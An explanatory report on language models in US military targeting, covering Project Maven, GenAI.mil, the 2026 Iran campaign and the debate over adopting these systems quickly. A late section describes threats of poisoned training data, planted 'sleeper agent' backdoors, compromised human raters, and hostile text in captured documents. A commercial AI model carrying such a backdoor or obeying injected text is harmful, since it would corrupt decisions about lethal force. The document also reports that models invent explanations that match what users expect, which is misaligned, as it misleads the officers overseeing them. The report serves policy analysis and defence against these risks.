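# Generative AI in military command and targeting: competition between militaries, weakened human judgement and AI error

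## What generative AI does between intelligence and a strike

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or plans in answer to a request. Armed forces have begun to use it to read intelligence, choose among possible targets and plan strikes. Most of this software consists of large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These are general-purpose models, built for many kinds of task rather than one defined use. Some officers and officials want to adopt them quickly, before rivals do. Others would allow a model only for a defined task on which it has been tested, and a third group would keep general-purpose models out of targeting altogether.

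Ukraine, Israel and China have worked on AI systems that support military decisions. The United States used language models in a large war in 2026, when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The Pentagon calls the campaign Operation Epic Fury.

### Maven and its language-model layer

The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that analysts had typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, and that Maven's engineers thought software could point them to the right moments. The engineers had in mind computer vision software, which developers train on images to recognise particular kinds of object. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data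 company, took its place.

Maven is now the name of a whole programme, and the Maven Smart System is the software platform within it that commanders and analysts use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and over 50,000 a year later, according to Stanley. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so the official count is safer to use.

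Specialists class Maven as a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no single clean definition in the literature and instead described such systems by six functions. The software takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of information among units, and connects directly to older military systems.

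Palantir added language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, lists three of the platform's tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions that use a language model without writing code. The platform needs a model from another company, and few were available on classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, after Palantir announced a partnership with it in November 2024. Its model Claude supplied Maven's language functions into 2026. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over contract terms and turned to other suppliers.

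### The steps of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding and identifying a possible target to approving a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. For planned air attacks, the US military uses a version with a fixed 72-hour timetable, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe in detail. Commanders issue guidance, staff develop and prioritise targets, planners match weapons and aircraft to them, and the headquarters then issues an air tasking order, which assigns every sortie for a 24-hour day. Targets that appear unexpectedly go through a faster procedure, but commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

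The first step, finding targets, relies mostly on computer vision. The models scan satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box on the analyst's screen around anything that resembles a target. Language models are used after that. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can process thousands of these detections and pick out patterns over time. They also let an analyst type a question in ordinary words, such as which of forty sites has had more lorries than usual this week. Previously, the analyst would have searched the map.

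To identify the object, someone must establish what it is and whether it is a legitimate military target. Maven shows the label that computer vision has assigned, and an analyst confirms or rejects it. The label may be enough for a tank, but it is much less useful for a building, because a picture of a roof seldom shows who works inside. Evidence about that tends to be in written reports. A language model can read those reports and summarise what they contain about the address, which computer vision cannot do.

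Staff then have to decide which targets matter most and how to attack them. In the older part of Maven, once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A language model can also draft whole courses of action, or rank the targets and explain the ranking in prose.

The clearest public description of that last use is in MIT Technology Review's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (March 2026). In it, an unnamed defence official described how staff could give a list of possible targets to a generative AI system on a classified network and ask it to rank them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft currently are. People would then check and evaluate the answer. The official gave this as an example and would neither confirm nor deny that it matched current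 practice. The official also said that generative AI was shortening the targeting process, but gave no details when the magazine asked how much faster the process would be once people had double-checked the output.

After a person approves a strike, Maven can send the target data and firing orders to artillery units automatically. Air attacks involve far more paperwork, including an air tasking order in a rigid format and written special instructions on procedures, airspace and communications. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could draft all of these documents and produce edited versions for allies, though none of the Air Force tools they identified appeared to manage the whole air tasking cycle.

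The last step is assessment, in which analysts compare new imagery and pilots' reports with the strike's intended effect. Maven already supports this work, and the two researchers expect language models to speed up the reading of reports.

It is unclear how much of the gain in speed comes from language models. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had then made it five times faster again. Advocates most often cite the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used Maven to do with about 20 people the targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the corps reached that level in 2022, and the published assessment of it dates from 2024, before Palantir announced that Claude was coming to classified networks, so the comparison mostly reflects the shared map, the data connections and computer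 vision. It also covers staffing and speed, not accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

### Why the answer is easy to read and hard to check

A large language model predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code by having it guess the next fragment of a passage and adjusting the model according to how wrong the guess was. Further training steers it towards answers that people find useful. When a user asks a question, the model calculates which fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many systems first search a database and add what they find to the question, so that the model has relevant documents to work from.

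This often produces an accurate summary, but the basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the source document unless engineers add a separate check. The model can produce a hallucination, which is a statement that its sources do not support, and word it much like a correct answer.

An analyst can check a yellow box on a video more easily than a sentence written by a language model. The box labels an object as a lorry, and the analyst can look inside it and agree or disagree. A language model might produce the sentence "the compound has served as a command post since Tuesday", which combines claims about a place, a use and a date, possibly from a dozen reports. To check it, the analyst has to open the reports, then search independently to find out whether the model left out a thirteenth that contradicts them. A ranked list is even harder to check, because the analyst has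 to compare the targets all over again. According to MIT Technology Review, the old Maven interface forced users to inspect the data on the map, while generative output is "easier to access but harder to verify".

The contrast has limits, because a correct box around a building does not establish that the building is a barracks, and a well-designed chatbot can link each sentence to its source. Such links make it quicker to check what the answer contains, but they do not help a reader find what the model left out.

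### GenAI.mil and agents

Most American military personnel encounter generative AI outside Maven. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots for everyday work and is open in principle to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The site handles sensitive but unclassified information, so it is meant for planning papers, logistics and administration. Targeting with classified intelligence happens on other networks.

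Use of GenAI.mil has grown very quickly, although the published counts do not all measure the same thing. Stanley told Congress in May that the platform had over 1.2 million users in total. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by mid-June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the number at almost 1.7 million in early July. By late September, Graham (2026) had reported a weekly count of over 2 million, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. About half a million "power users" rely on the platform heavily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

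The site also lets staff build agents, which are language models that choose and carry out a series of steps with software tools, rather than only replying as a chatbot does. Stanley counted more than 60,000 of them in May, but his examples, which include looking up federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, sound more like a chatbot that consults reference material than software that acts by itself. But in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an agent that cut the time for a standard incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. His team builds such tools on Maven as well as on GenAI.mil, so people who work on targeting can use the same method.

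### What officials have confirmed about Iran

The best-known figure from Operation Epic Fury is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Georgia Tech (2026) attributes to the Washington Post. CSIS repeats it as "more than 1,000" and considers that ten times what was possible before Maven.

In a sworn declaration of June 2026, Stanley credited Maven with enabling US forces to hit 2,000 separate targets with over 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. In testimony in May, he put the total at "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the period for the 13,000 as one month, which would average a little over 430 a day. All of these figures count targets that US forces struck with Maven's help, and none measures how many of those targets a language model suggested, ranked or even mentioned.

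Stanley testified that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that the time to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not specify which part of the targeting cycle takes seconds.

Officials have disclosed little about the models themselves. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify any. The government acknowledged that month that it was still using Claude for the war, according to AFP's report in Dawn, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). Accounts of what Claude did come from unnamed sources. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the process said Maven and Claude generated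 hundreds of possible targets before the war, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. The public record therefore shows that the military used Claude in the campaign, but not whether Claude or the older software around it found and ranked the targets.

Grok's part is just as uncertain, despite headlines crediting it with 2,000 strikes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that Stanley's June declaration is authentic. In it he said Grok was already in use in Project Maven and praised the efficiency it brought, but he credited the Maven Smart System with the 2,000 targets. Government lawyers submitted the declaration to defend the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit, which gave them a reason to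 stress the model's importance. Even so, eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* noted that they did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently.

Officials have been consistent about the role of people. Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and in April, in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, that "humans are always in the loop". Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. The phrase doesn't specify how long that person has to decide, what evidence they see, or how often they refuse.

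On the first day of the war a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. According to news organisations, US officials have confirmed American involvement, and early reports pointed to outdated targeting data. As of March, MIT Technology Review had found no evidence of what part, if any, generative AI had played. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

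When people demand that a military account for errors like this, they may be asking for an estimate of how many errors a system makes, of what kind and in what conditions, so that a commander knows what to expect before relying on it. Or they may be asking who must answer for a particular error, whether that is the officer who approved the strike, the commander who set the pace, the official who bought the software or the company that built it.

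## The case for adopting it fast

Officials who want to field generative AI quickly accept that it will sometimes go wrong, but argue that delay leads to deaths too, and that people without AI also hit the wrong buildings. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, made speed official policy on 9 January 2026 in the AI Acceleration Strategy. The six-page memorandum came from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon.

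### The January strategy

Hegseth assumes that military AI will remain a race for years, and that the side which fields new software and learns from it fastest will win. He asks his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend, so he is accepting some misbehaviour in order to move faster.

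He wants an "AI-first" force, in which units redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they first wrote them. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to set an example. One of them, Agent Network, will develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

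The strategy also contains the 30-day rule, in which Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release. He did not distinguish between models for drafting memos and models that help rank targets. He made the rule a primary criterion for future purchases because, he said, the Pentagon cannot work with models months or years old.

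A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement set by policy rather than by an act of Congress. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes limits on data sharing, security authorisations for software, contracting, hiring, and testing and certification. The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech that month in which he said officials would now treat such barriers as operational risks. He also ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so that a supplier's usage rules could not block a lawful mission.

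To judge progress, Hegseth asked for figures on how quickly units deploy AI, how long their operational cycles take, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not for an error rate.

The Pentagon has not always kept to this timetable. It missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven projects, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that the barriers it removed should have gone long ago. ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil almost nine months after the site opened, a step Vincent called long-anticipated. Change came faster on classified networks, where on 1 May the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier models, the most capable on the market, to eight. By 11 September it was poised to move all its classified work off Anthropic's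 models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What the June memorandum adds

On 5 June President Trump set a common AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, a change that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

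Trump's policy has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The 30-day deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the policy comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the policy's public text. Under adaptation, agencies should start with commercial or open-source products and build their own only where those don't meet their needs.

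Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is reliable and controllable enough for a stated use. In a memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Kane and Chaudhry object that he made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. They are right about the money, but the memorandum does assign the test methods to named officials.

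Under the assurance heading, the policy also requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as summarised by Fudan University, connected this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had tried to enforce limits on the use of Claude. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

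The paragraph on accountability states that commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable". The duties it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and it does not mention mistaken strikes.

### Rivals and unread intelligence

Both documents depend on the claim that rivals will not wait. Trump wrote that competitors were deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, cite Chinese research that reported 92 per cent accuracy in identifying US military aircraft on runways.

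These examples involve sensors and image recognition, so they are weak evidence that a headquarters needs to adopt a language model quickly. The argument also assumes that the first side to field a new model gains most from it. Kane and Chaudhry doubt this because they think success in military competition depends on how broadly a force can absorb a new capability, and a force can be first to buy a model that few of its units know how to use.

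The argument that militaries need AI to process their data has firmer support. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces collected huge amounts of intelligence on terrorism and often left much of it "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Project Maven was started to address the same problem, according to Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*. Votel favours AI in target selection because it can go through the material much faster than people can.

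A warning can't protect anyone if nobody opens the report it is in. A language model can at least open every report, but this only helps if its summary keeps the details that matter, such as a single line recording that a barracks has become a clinic.

### Speed and the team of twenty

Supporters also argue that faster decisions save their own side's lives. A rocket launcher that has just fired may move within minutes, and staff who find it and approve a strike before then can stop it from firing on their troops again. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer who writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concludes from the research that time is the most compelling measure of how well AI works in targeting. Annett (2026), a research fellow at the National Defense University, goes further in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*.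 She argues that events across land, sea, air, space and computer networks now move faster than people can follow unaided, and that the speed and quality of decisions will be decisive.

This argument is persuasive when slow decisions hold a force back, but often something else does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the Pentagon to use decision-support systems much more widely, point out that artillery units with faster targeting will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply also speeds up. They add that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless commanders also change who decides and who checks. Many targets also do not move, so an extra day spent checking a headquarters building that analysts listed months ago does little harm.

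Probasco (2024) wrote in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the XVIII Airborne Corps had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. By her account, the corps did this with 20 people, compared with about 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps' own exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco does not say what counted as matching, gives no performance figures or error rates for either team, and cites no source for the claim. She says it would be inappropriate to publish details of a system in operational use. The claim is therefore a judgement from people who knew the system well, and outsiders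 cannot check it. In 2026 she and Mikolic-Torreira made the stronger claim that 20 people accomplished what had required 2,000, citing only the earlier study.

The corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and the system became central to its targeting only by 2022. Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, a separate company ran continuous tests, and soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. Hegseth's strategy borrows the close contact between soldiers and engineers, but a new model every few weeks would leave less time to learn from testing and use.

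Army leaders hoped to go much further, to 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on targets in an hour. If a team of 20 split these evenly, with one person on each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Human error as the yardstick

One argument for adopting AI quickly is that it should be compared with the staff it would assist, who make mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an American aircraft's attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They also observe that AI, unlike a commander, does not need sleep or succumb to stress.

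CNA (2024), a research organisation that works for the US military, analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from two decades. It found four general types of human failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and neglect of measures that could have reduced the harm. Software that reads more than people can could plausibly improve understanding of the civilian environment. But these cases show only how people fail, not how often, and comparing people with machines requires error rates for both. Officials have released no error rates for Maven's language models.

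The strike on the school in Minab shows how quickly arguments about AI can go beyond the known facts. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school. The school was even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti concluded that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, since it could have compared the pictures or searched the internet.

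In July, however, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, a better tool for reading documents might only have added one more warning. Accounts of the target list also differ. Albergotti's account points to a list that the US had compiled over decades, while Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* mentions an AI-generated list but describes AI's part in the strike as unclear. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, neither side can safely use Minab as proof.

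AI may also lower the error rate without reducing the number of errors. Suppose a staff misidentifies 2 targets in every 100, and AI halves that to 1. If AI also lets the staff strike 1,000 targets instead of 100, the number of errors rises from 2 to 10. Albergotti, who thinks automation may well prove safer overall, acknowledges this danger.

Some supporters go further and claim that AI could spare civilians. Drawing on several thousand incidents, Lewis and Ilachinski proposed four initial uses. Software could send an alert when people enter a target area, or when a new image differs from the one planners used to estimate civilian harm. It could also detect that a drone has begun following the wrong vehicle, and recognise protected symbols such as a red cross. They tested the idea against a drone strike in Kabul and found that several such tools might have helped.

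All four uses depend mainly on image recognition. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) extends the case to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that include language models, and suggests they could fill gaps in human cognition that lead to civilian harm. In one of its examples, a team analysed social media during training and discovered a planned ambush. Planners could look for signs of civilians in the same way.

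This argument assumes that militaries will build AI to protect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski found no sign in 2022 that militaries were seeking equipment for that purpose. Trump's memorandum does name precise operations that minimise civilian harm as a benefit of AI. The public text of Hegseth's strategy contains the word "civilian" once, in a reference to Pentagon employees.

### Support, with a person in charge

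Supporters answer many worries about error by saying that AI only supports the decision. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Passing that test takes more than a commander's signature, and Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti that relying on machine outputs could short-circuit critical human review.

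Supporters differ on how humans should oversee these systems. Annett would keep a human in the loop for decisions that need legal clarity or could escalate a war. At other times she would put the human "on the loop", where the machine takes the initiative and a person supervises and can intervene. She wants commanders to shift between these arrangements as the pace and the risk change. An official who promises to keep a human in the loop at all times is committing to a stricter and slower arrangement than hers.

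Crifasi wants the Army to use AI in every phase of targeting and thinks it could remove human error from the vetting of targets, but he sets conditions that an off-the-shelf chatbot would have difficulty meeting. In his Modern War Institute essay, he endorses a study that rejected two AI methods because they could not explain their targeting solutions. He calls this a legal showstopper for commanders who must justify a strike. He adds that a commercial language model does not interpret even the word "destroy" as the Army does. In Army targeting, destroying a target means stopping it from performing its main function for the rest of the mission, not just damaging it. He would train models on military vocabulary and combine them with fixed rules and calculations of weapons' effects. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are similarly cautious about language models. They propose using them for narrow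 jobs in which invented statements are easier to avoid, such as preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to read.

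## The case for testing it first and the case for keeping it out of targeting

Crifasi takes adoption as the starting point and adds conditions. Other specialists also accept that armed forces will use language models, but they would test each use before approving it and withdraw approval when circumstances change. Their critics doubt that any conditions could make a general-purpose model fit to inform a decision to kill.

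### Approval for one task at a time

Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed version of the conditional position in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They see "nothing inherently inappropriate" in using a language model for decision support, but they advise commanders to look at a system's scope, its data and the way people work with it before relying on it.

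A system's scope is the set of tasks, inputs and conditions its makers intend it for. Some military software has a narrow scope, such as a tool that finds a sniper's blind spots from an image, so a commander can tell fairly easily whether a problem falls within it. This matters because AI systems tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Software trained to recognise flooded buildings from pictures of Houston might do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different, and its users would not always notice.

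Chatbot users have trouble seeing where the system's scope ends. Probasco and colleagues describe early product demonstrations that presented a language model as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. They expect operators to unknowingly use such a system beyond what its developers tested, because it answers every request in the same conversational way.

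The right scope also depends on the user. They think a trained intelligence officer can reasonably use a model that summarises reports, but that it would be irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot a missed indicator or a hallucination.

The paper examines whether the data behind a system can support its conclusions. Physics makes it possible to predict where a ballistic missile will land, but no comparable laws govern what an enemy commander will do, and the enemy is trying to hide it. Records of past wars are few, and some sensors produce too much information about one area while other areas go unobserved. More computing power does not fix these problems, so a confident forecast of enemy behaviour deserves more suspicion than a confident forecast of a missile's path.

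Probasco and colleagues warn that language models can make up reasons for their recommendations, and that these reasons tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. An officer who asks a model why it ranked a building first on a target list may therefore become more confident without having checked anything.

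The paper mostly proposes rules for people. Commanders would decide when, where and for what purpose a unit may use a system, and could reverse that decision. Operators would have to qualify, with examinations for those who work on lethal decisions, and units would need frequent recertification. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer", modelled on existing safety officers, who reports failures and mistakes to a central collection. The military would publish some of these reports, partly so that a rival is less likely to misread a malfunction as an attack. In April 2025 the Pentagon was still working out how to record such incidents.

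They cite the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun for last-ditch defence, as a precedent. It can fire by itself, but crews turn on that setting only under strict conditions and following a well-known procedure. A rule about which questions staff may ask a chatbot would be harder to write and enforce, because the gun has a single job and an obvious switch.

Kane and Chaudhry apply similar reasoning to current policy. The Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, they write, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment soon goes out of date. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark in which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Such a wide gap between models on the same kind of question is a good reason to test each new model before it replaces the last, even though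 the models in the benchmark are now old and answering short factual questions is not targeting work.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that testing helps adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has documented how it fails, and then they work around it in the field. They point out that the Pentagon added suppliers to its classified networks in May without expanding its evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match.

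### Starting with ammunition

Militaries could apply these conditions by starting with work in which a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worked out how AI could help keep artillery units supplied. At present, units report how much ammunition they have, how fast they use it and how much they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff check them, find out what the depots hold, write an order and then look for lorries, crews and safe routes.

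Maven already contains the planned targets, so it could forecast demand for ammunition. If it also had data on stocks and transport, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review, and plan deliveries with the kind of algorithms parcel companies use. A mistake might leave a battery short of shells when it needs them, which could get soldiers killed, but it would not put a clinic on a target list.

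Little of this requires generative AI. The two researchers think the problem calls for better data and "scoped AI applications", and they explicitly reject one huge language-model agent that "does it all". Their other case, planning air attacks, is closer to targeting than the title *Beyond Targeting* suggests, because it includes developing and prioritising the target list.

They acknowledge that engineers generally lack tools that can detect an AI failure automatically or warn an operator that a particular answer is more likely to be wrong. Certification and incident records can reduce repeat mistakes, but a mistaken strike can be recorded only after it happens. The conditional position therefore depends heavily on tests that resemble the war in which the system will operate.

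### No boundary, no safety case

Heidy Khlaaf worked on safety in nuclear defence and aviation before joining OpenAI, and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She shares CSET's concern about scope but reaches a different conclusion.

Safety engineers must make a claim narrow enough to turn out false, such as that a valve will close within two seconds at a given pressure, and then test it. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) call this a claim-oriented approach and complain that discussions of military AI have neglected it. The engineers' evidence goes into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. If nobody can state the use, the engineers have nothing definite to prove. *Mind the Gap* does not put the point so bluntly, but it follows from the method, and it is the main reason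 to treat a general-purpose model differently from software that recognises tanks.

A safety case also needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. In his view, technical experts in a democracy estimate a risk, and public institutions decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and use talk of an arms race with China to justify a looser standard. They note that Starr developed his methods during an actual nuclear arms race.

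The history is good evidence that safety limits are possible despite competition, but it is less useful for setting one for targeting. Starr's limit covered accidental deaths from a civilian power source, whereas a strike is meant to destroy something and often to kill. A standard for targeting would have to separate mistaken identification from the civilian deaths that planners foresee and accept.

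Khlaaf also rejects the distinction most officials rely on between a system that advises a person and a weapon that selects targets by itself. In a statement on AI Now's website, she argues that if models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic has said of its own, they are also too unreliable for decision support, because a person under time pressure may simply approve what the machine recommends. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises the related concern that these systems shape the available choices before a person is involved. Even an officer who can reject targets on the list cannot easily consider one that the software left off.

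Showing that a system is unfit to act alone does not show that it is unfit to advise. Commanders take advice every day from junior analysts whom they would never allow to order a strike. Khlaaf is right only if the people checking the machine catch few of its errors, and researchers have tried to measure this in experiments on automation bias.

She also argues that errors accumulate. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 interview about a report by AI Now and Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, she described targeting as a chain of different algorithms that feed into one another. If three such steps are each right nine times in ten and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. A person who checks the final recommendation may not know which step went wrong.

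Her own numbers are much lower. She told Democracy Now! that the systems' baseline accuracy is 30 to 60 per cent, and she mentioned a rate of 50 per cent in her statement on the AI Now site. She did not give a source or specify the task in either place. By the standard of *Mind the Gap*, her claim lacks a defined scope, and the case for keeping these systems out of targeting is stronger without it.

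### What a commercial model brings with it

Even an accurate model could be unsafe if an enemy had tampered with it. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can plant malicious examples in the web text used to train commercial models. They also warn of "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that could compromise a model after a military has adopted it. A model would also learn the wrong behaviour if an adversary recruited some of the people who rate its answers during training, or if those people did the job badly.

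Armed forces normally guard against such tampering by tracking and documenting every component throughout development and manufacture. Khlaaf and her co-authors argue that commercial models lack this traceability for both their data and the human labour behind them. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

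A classified network makes it harder for outsiders to query the model, and so to extract information from it or trick it directly. But it does not protect against training data that an attacker poisoned before the model was installed, and a captured document or intercepted message can still carry hostile text into the system.

Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to examine whether the military should build its own model, since this could improve traceability. They don't think it would be enough, because they expect such a model to remain inaccurate and vulnerable to attacks that extract data from its answers. Commercial models have also absorbed personal information that an enemy could use to find and target civilians, so they would keep both that information and military systems separate from commercial models.

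In 2024 Khlaaf and her co-authors wrote that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models. Khlaaf now says more firmly that, whatever the level of human oversight, language models fall far short of the reliability long required of defence systems.

### Whether the limits would hold

Both camps think that a model's fluency hides its mistakes and that human approval does not make an unreliable system safe. Either could endorse the argument in *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that the focus should shift to whether systems are fit for purpose in the conditions where forces actually use them.

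The two sides disagree about whether limits on use will hold once a war begins. Supporters of conditional use can point to the XVIII Airborne Corps, where soldiers switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. That is encouraging, but the soldiers were working mostly with computer vision, whose mistakes are easier to spot than an omission from an AI-written summary.

Supporters of conditional use have described how limits erode. Probasco and colleagues warn that organisations may assume faster software needs fewer people and press commanders to "do more with less". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect leaders to underestimate how much time and how many people a difficult judgement still requires. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's testing rules. A commander may therefore have to go against superiors' wishes to keep a model within its tested uses.

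Software could make the limits firmer. Probasco and colleagues want technical guardrails as well as written guidelines. Engineers could, for example, block a model from producing ranked target lists. But the military or its contractor would also control that setting and could change it in a crisis.

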